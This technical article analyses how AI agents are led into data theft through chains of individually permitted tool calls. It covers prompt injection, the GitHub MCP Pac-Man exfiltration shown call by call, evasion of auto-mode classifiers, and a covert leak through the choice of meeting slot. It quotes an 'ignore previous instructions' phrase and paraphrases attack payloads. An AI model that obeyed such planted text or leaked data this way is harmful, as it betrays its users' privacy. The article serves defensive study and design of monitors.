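# Attacks made of individually valid tool calls in an AI agent's session

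## Tool calls, sessions and the three capabilities that make data theft possible

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results. The tools are ordinary functions that do things like read a file, search a mailbox or open a web page. Software around the model usually checks each call before running it, but an attacker can steal data without defeating any of those checks. For example, the agent might read a private document with one permitted call and send the contents to an outsider with another. This is a read-then-send chain, and it depends on the agent carrying data from the first call to the second.

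### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. The program that runs it supplies the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model responds with either prose for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `read_file` with a document's path. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), describes the rest of the process as a loop in which the program runs the model on all the input accumulated so far, extracts the tool call from its output, executes the call and appends the result to the input. The program repeats these steps until the model stops making tool calls or a budget runs out.

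The accumulated input fills the model's context window, the text it works from. A session is one run with one context window, from the user's first request until the program discards that context. The trace is the ordered list of tool calls in a session. Appending a tool's result to the context is the step that matters for security, because it can put a stranger's web page into the same text as the user's request, and the model chooses every later call based on both.

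Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a program lists and calls tools that run on separate servers. The protocol used to have its own sessions, in a narrower sense of the word, but its *Key Changes* (2026) lists their removal in the July 2026 revision. A server that needs to keep state across calls now issues a handle, which later calls pass back as an ordinary tool argument. So nothing in the protocol links one call to the previous one. The history is stored in the agent's context window and in any log kept by the program that runs the agent.

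### What each check has to go on

A per-call check allows or blocks a tool call based on that call alone. It runs after the program extracts the call and before the program executes it. Four kinds are common, and they differ mostly in how much information they receive.

Schema validation checks that a call matches the tool's declared form, meaning that the function exists, the required arguments are present, and numeric arguments are numbers. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) change log, servers report validation errors in a form that lets the model correct itself and try again. Validation catches malformed calls, but a hijacked call can be well-formed. In one scenario that Kurakin and colleagues built, a user asks for a tutoring session, the attacker's text arrives inside the booking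 tool's reply, and the model's next call records blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker. They counted an attack as a success only if the tool name and argument names matched the attacker's goal exactly and the values matched almost exactly, so every success they report was a well-formed call.

Permission lists set which tools an agent may use and with which arguments. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, for example, allows a server to show a caller only the tools that the caller's credentials cover. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a fixed list of tools that run without further review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and text searches are on the list because they cannot modify anything. That makes sense for preventing deleted files, but it also means that the steps of a data theft that read the data run without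 review. Users' own lists can be much looser. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allow a whole interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything.

An approval prompt shows a person one proposed command. The 2025 MCP specification recommends showing users a call's inputs before it runs, expressly to avoid data exfiltration. But Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt partway through the session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify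 replacing the prompt with a classifier, so it had a stake in them. A tired user would presumably be even less likely to catch an attack made of two harmless-looking calls, though the experiment did not test that.

The classifier is a second model that acts as judge. In Claude Code's auto mode, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own prose. Anthropic removed the results so that hostile text in them could not reach the judge, and the prose so that the agent could not persuade it to approve a call. This is more than a per-call check because the judge also sees earlier calls, but it does not see what those calls returned. Anthropic argues that the judge rarely needs the results, because posting a file of credentials to an outside address goes against the user's wishes whatever prompted it. That argument would be more convincing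 for a call that names the credentials than for one that carries an innocuous-looking string.

The argument holds when the danger is visible in the call itself. Anthropic acknowledges that the judge cannot trace where the values in a call came from. For example, it cannot tell whether the agent got a job number from a query or made it up. In Anthropic's own tests, the full pipeline missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. A later version also looks up whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, since the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

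### Why planted instructions work

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The term dates from 2022 and is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison misleads people because SQL injection has a real fix. A parameterised query keeps the submitted value in a slot that the database engine never interprets as a command.

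A language model has no such slot. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the user's request and the stranger's web page. In David C's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give priority to its operator. Both help, but the model itself still does not enforce the distinction between data and instructions. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He expects, though he has not proved, that injection may never have a complete fix.

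The evidence of the past year mostly supports him. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods that adapt to the defence. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. Kurakin and colleagues then tested newer models with sixteen cooperating attack agents. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 of 100 scenarios and all 320 attempts in 66. No other model withstood all 320 in more than 10 scenarios. Google's defences outside the model were switched off for these tests, and the planted goals were harmless, so a model that refuses obvious theft might do better in practice.

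The attack texts that succeed are often mundane, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording has little to detect. Nasr and colleagues print one in which company policy supposedly requires deleting a tracking file whenever someone reschedules a meeting. Another presents the attacker's calls as steps the system needs before it can do what the user asked. Kurakin and colleagues similarly noticed that their strongest attacker was better than weaker ones at making the unwanted call look necessary for the user's task.

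### The lethal trifecta

How much harm a planted instruction can do depends on the agent's tools. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, identifies three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He claims that an attacker can easily trick any agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it out. Each capability is common, and a single email tool can provide all three.

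| Capability | Two tools that supply it | How an email tool supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to private data | A file reader; a connector to private code repositories | It reads the user's inbox |
| Exposure to untrusted content | A web page reader; a reader of public bug reports | Anyone who knows the address can write to it |
| Ability to communicate externally | A tool that makes web requests; a tool that posts to a public repository | It sends and forwards messages |

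In Willison's example, an attacker sends a message asking the user's assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails to a given address and then delete them. An email assistant is supposed to read, forward and delete mail.

Egress, the capability that people most easily overlook, is any channel through which data can reach a place an outsider can read. It includes much more than sending messages. Loading an image from a web address sends that address to whoever runs the server, and the address can contain stolen text. Clicking a link does the same.

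Even a tool meant only for reading can leak private data one character at a time. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on the page-fetching tool in Claude's chat product. Anthropic had restricted the tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so the agent could not compose an address containing private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a pretext for spelling out the user's name. The agent followed one permitted link after another, leaving the user's name, home city and employer in the site's log. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

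A filter that catches 95% of attacks probably wouldn't make the combination safe, because an attacker chooses the attempts and can keep making them. Willison is suspicious of products that claim this rate, since in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success in fifty attempts would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from failures should do better than one who guesses blindly.

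The strongest opposing result comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which Anthropic reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against the Claude models tested in auto mode. However, the testers had optimised those attacks against an older model, so this was not an adaptive test like the one that broke the twelve defences. Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Within weeks, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) passed on a report from the security researcher Johann Rehberger of an attack that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. That figure is also uncertain, because the reported rates of 60 to 80% rest on sets of five runs, as Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Still, a few successes are enough to show that attacks on auto mode can work, and Anthropic itself writes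 that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

Willison proposes removing one of the three capabilities, and he thinks the outward channel is usually the easiest to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes this approach by limiting outbound network requests, but it does not block injected text from reaching the model. Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a design rule based on a similar three-way division.

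### What the attacker controls

The attacker in a read-then-send chain is an outsider who controls some of the content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email, a bug report or a shared document. The user is honest, the tools work as described, and the checks run as intended. This differs from jailbreaking, where the user tries to get the model past its own safeguards. It also excludes malicious tool servers and models that pursue their own goals.

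Nasr and colleagues assume that an attacker may know how a defence works and have plenty of computing power, as is normal in computer security. Their experiments, and those of Kurakin and colleagues, also let the attacker try many texts and learn from the results. An outsider who can only send emails may get no such feedback, and has to practise on a copy of the system or on the live one. Practising on the live system can leave failed tool calls in its logs, which David C advises operators to watch for as an early sign of an attack.

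## The GitHub demonstration of May 2025: from a public issue to private code

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone with an account can file an issue, meaning a bug report or a request, on a public repository. GitHub publishes an MCP server whose tools let an agent read issues and files and propose changes. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, showed that a stranger could use one public issue to make an agent publish information from its user's private repositories.

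### How the attack ran

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration account with one public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories containing personal projects and sensitive information about the account's owner. The agent was Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, running in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat app for personal computers. The researchers had connected GitHub's server to the account.

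They then filed an issue on the Pac-Man repository. Willison's note on the case, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, quotes the planted text, which reads like a suggestion from an admirer. The supposed admirer regrets that the project's author is not better known and, to remedy this, asks for someone to read the README (the introductory page) of every repository the author owns and add a chapter about him.

The user only had to ask the agent to look at the repository's open issues. The agent listed them and followed the instructions in the planted one. It read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to a repository's files) on the public Pac-Man repository. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private projects, his plan to move to South America and his salary.

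The researchers warn about proprietary code, but their demonstration leaked personal information. That probably makes little difference to the risk, because the tool that reads a README can also read a source file. A more serious gap is that Invariant Labs reports no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. The company also writes that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack, but it names none of them and gives no figures, and it was selling a competing product.

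Willison called the case an instance of the lethal trifecta. GitHub's server alone supplied all three capabilities: it could read private repositories, read issues written by strangers, and write to a public page.

### The calls one at a time

The table below reconstructs the session from Invariant Labs' written account, using the tool names of GitHub's server. It leaves out repeated and preparatory steps, such as reading several private READMEs or creating a branch (a separate line of changes within a repository). The verdicts follow from the information each check receives. Invariant Labs did not test the checks separately.

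| Tool | Arguments | Schema validation | Token permissions | User approving this call alone | What the session holds afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `list_issues` | Open issues of the public Pac-Man repository | Valid | Allowed: anyone may read them | Approves, because this is the task | The user's request and the planted text |
| `search_repositories` | Repositories belonging to the account's owner | Valid | Allowed: the token covers his private repositories | Probably approves, because a search changes nothing | Also the names of his private repositories |
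| `get_file_contents` | The README of a private repository | Valid | Allowed: the token covers the file | Probably approves, because he owns the file and nothing has left yet | Also his salary and plan to move |
| `create_or_update_file` | The Pac-Man README with a new chapter about the author | Valid | Allowed: he may write to his own repository | Approves if he skims; may refuse if he reads the chapter | The same, with the private details now on a public branch |
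| `create_pull_request` | A title and the branch containing the new chapter | Valid | Allowed: he may propose changes | Approves, because this is routine work | The same, with a public announcement of the change |

Every call uses a real tool with arguments of the right form. Every call also stays within the permissions of the access token, the credential that determines what the server may do on GitHub for the user. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server can reach the private repositories because it works on the user's own account. The attacker does not need an account with access to them.

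Of these checks, only the user has a real chance of stopping the theft. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, and a person who read the new chapter before approving it would notice his own salary in it. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers agree careful approval would avoid the attack but suspect that many users choose "always allow". Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve nearly all prompts, which also suggests that users may not catch the attack.

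Even the careful user succeeds only because he knows the salary is his and is private, and the call does not include that information. A program that received the same call would have a sentence about a salary and the name of a public repository, with no record that the sentence came from a private file. The sentence alone would not reveal a leak, because many people publish facts about themselves in a README. The user would also find it harder to recognise less familiar material, such as twenty lines of an employer's code inside a larger change. By the time the agent opens the pull request, the private text is already on the branch, so that call need not contain any of it.

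The evidence of theft is in the relation between two calls, the read from a private repository and the write to a public one. Researchers have since formally proved that checking each call separately can miss this kind of attack.

### One repository per session

Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching its server, because the server's code worked correctly. It recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs and monitoring what it does.

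The simplest limit is a narrower token. A token that covered only the Pac-Man repository would have prevented the agent from reading the private README, whatever instructions the planted issue contained. GitHub leaves this choice to users, advising them in the server's documentation to enable whatever permissions they "feel comfortable granting". But a token's permissions are set in advance, so someone who works on ten repositories in a week needs either one token for all ten or a new token for each task. Invariant Labs calls permissions of this kind too rigid.

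Its alternative is a session-level policy that allows an agent to use any one repository, but only one per session. The published rule compares each call with the calls before it. If *a* is an earlier call on a repository and *b* is a later one, the rule blocks *b* whenever

repo(*a*) ≠ repo(*b*) or owner(*a*) ≠ owner(*b*).

In the demonstration, listing the Pac-Man issues ties the session to the Pac-Man repository. The rule then blocks the agent from reading the private README, so the salary never enters the context and a later call cannot leak it. The rule would still allow the write to the Pac-Man README, because that call concerns the same repository as the first.

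The rule may not cover searches, because a search for the owner's repositories takes a query and may have no repository argument to compare. Unless the full policy handles searches separately, the agent would still learn the names of the private repositories and could write them into the Pac-Man README. Invariant Labs counts those names among the leaked information. They are less sensitive than a salary, but the name of an unannounced product can also be a secret.

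The rule also does not distinguish private repositories from public ones, or reads from writes, and most of its drawbacks follow from this. It stops an agent from changing a library and then updating the application that uses it. It also stops an agent from consulting a public project's documentation while working on private code, although this only brings public information into the private project. The owner condition interferes with work on a fork, which is a personal copy of someone else's repository. The fork and the original usually have the same name but different owners, so the agent cannot read one and write to the other. These limits matter little to a maintainer who only wants help with one project's bug reports, but they would block a good part of the work at a company whose product is spread over thirty repositories.

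The one-repository rule also fails to stop a theft that stays inside one repository. A public repository can have private parts. GitHub's documentation for a labelling package for its server lists several, including draft releases, unpublished security advisories and the alerts that GitHub raises when it finds a leaked password or key. Such an alert can include the secret itself. An agent with access to the alerts could read one and paste it into a public issue on the same repository without breaking the rule. Because the rule compares only repository calls, it also wouldn't stop the agent from sending a private file out through a tool unrelated to GitHub.

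A narrower rule could allow reads from any repository but block public writes once the session has read something private. This would permit most of the legitimate tasks above and still stop the Pac-Man chain, at the write instead of the read. It is one of the rules that close egress, and unlike the one-repository rule, it requires knowing which results are private.

For monitoring, Invariant Labs recommends its own scanner, MCP-scan, which can run as a proxy between the agent and the server and check traffic as it passes. It also logs the calls. A log alone would help the owner work out what had happened, but the pull request would already be public by then.

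### What GitHub has changed

Since the demonstration, GitHub has added several protections to the server, and it is worth running each of them against the Pac-Man attack.

In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning the inputs of tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scan is on by default, and the server blocks any call that contains a secret, although most users can override the block. This per-call check works well for credentials because many of them have a recognisable form, which a salary does not. GitHub warns that the scan will not stop leaks of data other than secrets, so it would not have blocked the Pac-Man chapter.

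In December, GitHub (2025) added default filters that remove hidden text from issues and pull requests: invisible characters, concealed HTML, and parts of code blocks that a web browser does not display. The filters make it harder to hide instructions from human maintainers. They would not have removed the text of the Pac-Man issue, which was in ordinary, readable English.

The same release introduced lockdown mode, which addresses the problem much more directly. When a user turns it on, the server withholds content in public repositories that was written by people without push access, the right to change the repository directly. The tool that reads a single issue returns an error if an outsider wrote the issue, and the tools that read comments and reviews leave out outsiders' contributions. An attacker like the one in the demonstration has no push access, so the planted text should never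 reach the agent. It is unclear whether the mode covers `list_issues`, the tool that returns a repository's issues together. GitHub's December list of affected tools does not include it, but GitHub elsewhere describes the mode as covering issues in general.

The user in the demonstration had asked to see the open issues, and on a popular public project, outsiders write most of them. Lockdown mode would protect that user by withholding much of what they asked for, which may be why GitHub left it off by default.

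The December release also lets users load individual tools instead of whole groups. GitHub presents this mainly as a way to save space in the context window, but it is also a security measure. An agent with only the tools for reading files and issues cannot write to a public repository, whatever it has read. It could still summarise the bug reports for the user, but it could not fix them. In January, GitHub (2026) began hiding tools that the access token does not permit. This would not have helped the Pac-Man user, whose token permitted every call.

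The most relevant change is the labelling package, which marks each tool result as public or private and as trusted or untrusted. Issues on a public repository are labelled public and untrusted, while files from a private repository are labelled private and trusted, since only collaborators can add to it. With these labels, a program could recognise that the write to the Pac-Man README would put private data in a public place. GitHub (2026) had published an early version by May 2026.

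Search results are hard to label because one search can return both public and private repositories. In an early pull request, GitHub marked the whole result as public if any repository in it was public. An agent could then have leaked the names of private repositories because they were labelled public. The current package marks the whole result as private if any part of it is private. According to its documentation, this is because an agent can copy the items anywhere together once they are together in its context.

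For now the labels only provide information. The package does not enforce them, and GitHub assigns enforcement to a separate service. The early pull requests attach labels only when the user has turned on the optional Insiders mode.

Another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, runs agents automatically on events such as a new issue. There, GitHub has made more progress on filtering out untrusted content than on preventing leaks of private data. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that lets a maintainer set a minimum level of trust for whatever the agent reads. At the "approved" level, the agent reads public content only if an owner, member or collaborator wrote or endorsed it. The maintainer can also list the repositories the agent may use. However, GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter cannot prevent leaks from one repository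 to another, because the system records where private data goes but does not yet block it.

Levi's *GitLost*, a July 2026 report from the security company Noma, demonstrated such a leak in Agentic Workflows. A crafted issue on an organisation's public repository led the agent to disclose data from the organisation's private ones. The same pattern worked on a newer GitHub product more than a year after the Pac-Man demonstration.

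### Injection attempts outside demonstrations

Researchers carried out both the Pac-Man and GitLost attacks. Two kinds of evidence bear on whether criminals do the same, and they are easy to confuse: discoveries of planted text and confirmed thefts.

Plenty of web pages contain planted text. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers looked for phrases such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", had Gemini classify the matches, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the early matches were false alarms, often articles about prompt injection. The real attempts included pranks, search-engine manipulation, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away from a site. A few aimed to steal data, but these were crude, and the example Google shows is a website author's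 experiment. Google found no significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the starting number, so the absolute increase could be small. The search also missed most social media and all private email, because Common Crawl does not include them. Judging by the text that Willison quotes, the search might have missed the Pac-Man issue even if the archive had included it, because a polite request to credit an author matches none of the familiar phrases. Google acknowledges that its method can miss unusual wording.

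In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report from the security company Forcepoint in the same month, Sewani describes ten examples on live websites. One is an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, another contains a command to delete files, and a third is a request for a poem about corn. Only one seeks a secret key, and it may be part of a puzzle, because it also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term from security competitions. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique. The examples support this as a claim about what attackers plant, but he names no victim and no agent that obeyed.

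Later reports show clearer criminal intent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, that tried to get agents to pay in cryptocurrency. One used a fake documentation page to sell programming agents a worthless $3 licence key. In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reported Forever Security's claim that it had found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. The file directed agents to install malware and send out session tokens, which are credentials for a logged-in account. The company says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. Of these reports, this one comes closest to describing an attempted data theft from a real victim, but it relies on the vendor's own account.

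The closest case to a confirmed theft involves Cline, which makes a programming agent. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, the company had set up Claude to sort incoming GitHub issues and had given it a tool for running shell commands. Any GitHub user could therefore put instructions in an issue title and try to get Claude to run commands on Cline's build system. From there an attacker could tamper with stored build files and reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline acted only after he published it on 9 February. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which remained available for about eight hours.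 This version installed a legitimate program that users had not requested, and Cline found no theft of user data.

Somebody certainly misused a stolen credential, but how they got it is less certain. The Hacker News (2026) presents Khan's attack route as the one used, while SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested only on a copy of the repository. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the credential theft to 27 January and describes the evidence as more consistent with a security researcher's demonstration than with a malicious campaign.

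Even if Khan's route is the right one, it differs from the Pac-Man chain. The injection would have let the attacker run code on Cline's build system, and that code would have done the stealing. A read-then-send chain needs only permitted reads and writes, not the ability to run code. None of these reports confirms that a criminal has stolen data that way. This offers only limited reassurance that the attack is rare, because a successful chain leaves a log of valid calls that the user's own agent made with the user's own token.

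## Why a check on each call misses the chain: a proof and its tests

In the Pac-Man session, no per-call check had any record that the sentence about a salary came from a private file. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove that for some policies no improvement to the check, such as a more capable judge, helps as long as the check receives only the current call. They present this as an instance of a long-established result about access control, and the proof needs only two calls.

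### Two calls and one decision

Let *a* stand for "read a private file" and *b* for "send a message". (Zhu and Wang leave the calls abstract.) The agent may do either one alone, since users want files summarised and messages sent, but the policy forbids the sequence *ab*. The permitted traces are

*L* = {ε, *a*, *b*},

where ε is the empty trace of a session in which the agent has not called anything yet. This set also leaves out *ba*, in which the message goes out before the agent reads the file. That sequence leaks nothing, and adding it to *L* would not change the proof.

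Suppose the agent proposes *b* in two sessions. In the first it has done nothing before, and in the second it has just read the file. In both sessions the check receives the same input, which is the call and a fixed list that permits both *a* and *b*, so it has to give the same answer. If it allows *b*, the theft succeeds in the second session, and if it blocks *b*, it stops a harmless message in the first.

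The check's method makes no difference, because even a larger model with a better prompt gets the same input in both sessions. Deciding at random doesn't help either. A check that blocks *b* with probability *p* stops a fraction *p* of the thefts and the same fraction of the harmless messages.

A judge can flag many faulty runs without detecting any faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and asked a 14-billion-parameter model to find them from the user's request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the original clean runs at the same rate because the text it received was identical. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the flag rate on faulty runs minus the rate on the clean runs they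 came from, which was zero for these four kinds.

The proof depends on the two sends being identical, and in real attacks they often aren't. A message containing a password is a different call from one that says "see you at noon", and a judge may well stop it. A theft gets through when an innocent session could have produced the same call. The case in the Pac-Man chapter comes close to this.

Zhu and Wang also tested the point on 48 pairs of scripted workflows. The workflows in each pair share a task, a starting state and a set of tools, but one drifts from what the user authorised. In their leading example, an agent may select an unreviewed build of a program and may direct live traffic to the selected build, but it must record a review between the two steps.

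| What the check receives | Drifted cases that reached a forbidden state, out of 48 |
| --- | --- |
| The current call and a fixed list | 33 |
| The current call and the declared purpose of the step | 33 |
| The final state, after the calls have run | 33, all detected too late |
| The history, the planned calls and the task's rules | 0 |

All four checks let the 48 benign cases finish, so the extra information blocked no useful work in this set. The check that used each step's declared purpose stopped a few more of the drifted cases than the fixed list did, but none of the 33 that ended in a forbidden state. Zhu and Wang built the cases to contain such violations, and no language model made the decisions, so these figures don't estimate how often agents go wrong. The workflows also cover much more than data theft.

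Language models do carry out chains of this general kind. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tests 483 chains of calls that mostly look harmless one at a time, and reports an average attack success rate of 91.2% across eight agents. The attacker in these tests is the user, so the figure does not measure the risk to an honest user whose agent reads a stranger's text.

### One bit of memory

The check on *b* lacks a single fact: whether the agent has already read a private file in this session. One bit can store that. It starts at 0, and the check then follows three rules:

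1. If the agent reads a private file, set the bit to 1.
2. If the agent proposes to send something, allow the call when the bit is 0 and block it when the bit is 1.
3. Allow every other call and leave the bit as it is.

The trace *b* now passes, *ab* stops at the send, and *ba* passes. The contradiction in the proof disappears because the check no longer receives the same input in the two sessions.

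This rule long predates AI agents. It is the first example in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), where it is called "No Send after FileRead". One intended use was mobile code, meaning programs that a computer receives from elsewhere and runs. Schneider enforces such rules with a security automaton, a state machine that runs beside a program and checks each step before the program takes it. In this example the automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The second state has no transition for a send, so the automaton halts the program if it tries to send after reading a file.

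Schneider also showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point in a single run and nothing afterward can repair it. A rule against sending after a private read is a safety property because the violation is complete at the send, and the trace up to that point contains both the read and the send.

This also separates the two-call proof from a more pessimistic argument. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, point out that a check on only the immediate step misses later harm. They argue that predicting the harm would mean solving the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer in every case. Schneider's monitor lets the agent read the file and, if the agent later tries to send something, checks what has already happened, so it doesn't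 have to predict anything.

The rule is harder to enforce on a real system than to state. "Send" has to cover every way data can leave the system, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". "Read" has to cover every source of private data. The monitor must also store the bit where the agent's tools cannot change it.

After a private read, the one-bit rule blocks even messages that contain nothing from the file. Schneider had already noted that a monitor cannot enforce exactly the policy "no information flows from here to there", only a stricter rule that guarantees it. A monitor that stores more about the session can be less strict. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for agent permissions, describes a monitor that stores a label for each call it admits and records which earlier values the call used. With these records, it can treat a send that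 uses a private value differently from one that does not.

Another way to add memory is to show a language-model judge the whole session. The judge then has the evidence but may still overlook it. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, gave a Gemini-3-Flash judge the full transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the benchmark's grader. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader caught by matching call arguments against fixed rules. When the judge also received the server's logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The sample is small, but the result supports enforcing a rule in code wherever the rule can be written down.

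The judge's instructions matter too. When Mohammadi showed the 14-billion-parameter judge every step but asked only whether the reply was right, its flag rate on faults that left the reply unchanged was 69 percentage points higher than on the clean originals. Telling it to check each step raised the difference to 100 points.

### A leak that only a second session reveals

Even a monitor that keeps a full record of the session cannot enforce some policies. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting. He lets it share when he is free or busy, but not why he is busy. The assistant reads the calendar, works out the free slots and offers one. The table compares two possible sessions.

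| | Session A | Session B | Symbol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request and stated purpose | Find a time for a team meeting | The same | low |
| What the assistant may reveal | Which slots are free | The same slots are free | *D*(hi) |
| What it may not reveal | One busy slot is an ordinary meeting | That slot is a confidential interview | The rest of hi |
| What it offers | Slot 10 | Slot 11 | α(obs) |

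Each session looks faultless because the assistant offers a time that is free and doesn't mention the interview. But if it offers slot 10 whenever the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 whenever it is an interview, anyone who knows the pattern can work out which it was. The assistant leaks the secret through its choice between two permitted answers, and a taint label on the private text can't track the leak because none of that text leaves the session.

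The channel carries little data, because a choice among *k* slots can convey at most log₂ *k* bits. With ten free slots, each offer can convey one decimal digit. Stealing source code this way would be impractical, but four offers would be enough for a four-digit PIN.

The policy that this assistant breaks is a condition on pairs of sessions: if two sessions have the same request and the same authorised information, they must disclose the same thing. In symbols, for any two traces *t* and *t′* that the agent can produce,

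if low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t′*)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t′*)).

The term low(*t*) is the request and other ordinary input, hi(*t*) is the sensitive context that the agent may read, and obs(*t*) is what the agent discloses. The function *D* picks out the part of the sensitive context that the purpose allows the agent to use, here the pattern of free and busy slots. The function α picks out the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and the recipient, and leaves out incidental wording. Sessions A and B have the same low and *D*(hi) but different α(obs), so together they break the condition.

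Computer scientists call a policy on sets of runs a hyperproperty. Schneider had already recognised that information flow is a policy of this kind. Whether information passes from *x* to *y* in one run depends partly on the values *y* takes in other possible runs.

Pandey and colleagues then prove that a monitor of single traces which never raises a false alarm detects no violation of the purpose condition. The proof runs as follows:

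1. Take any trace *t*, and imagine an agent that can produce only that trace.
2. The condition compares pairs of traces, and the only pair available is *t* with itself.
3. The trace *t* discloses the same thing as itself, so this agent satisfies the condition.
4. An alarm on *t* would therefore be a false alarm, and a monitor that never raises one must let *t* pass.
5. Since *t* could be any trace, the monitor lets every trace pass, including sessions A and B.

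The result holds for every choice of *D* and α, and for any monitor that judges one session at a time, including one that can read the reasons in the calendar.

The proof is short because of how it defines a false alarm. An operator might object that an alarm on session A would have been justified, since the session did come from a leaky assistant. Pandey and colleagues answer this objection with a second theorem, for agents that behave partly at random, as language models usually do. One assistant might choose between slots 10 and 11 by coin toss, while another chooses based on the reason for the busy slot. Both can produce session A. A monitor given only the request, the free slots and the offer has to treat the two assistants alike, so it is wrong about one of them. This is the same argument as in the two-call case, applied to two assistants instead of two histories.

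Randomness also makes comparing sessions less conclusive. The coin-tossing assistant will sometimes offer different slots in sessions A and B without leaking anything. An auditor would need many sessions with varied calendars, and would get statistical evidence instead of proof.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants to detect such leaks can accept false alarms, audit the agent offline, or compare sessions while the agent is in use. The one-bit rule is an extreme case of accepting false alarms, because it would stop this leak by blocking every offer made after the assistant had read the reasons, including those that leak nothing. It may be more practical to prevent the leak by having the system write the offer from the free and busy slots alone, so that the reasons cannot influence it. This requires an extra run and gives up whatever use the reasons might have had, such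 as showing which appointment would be easy to move.

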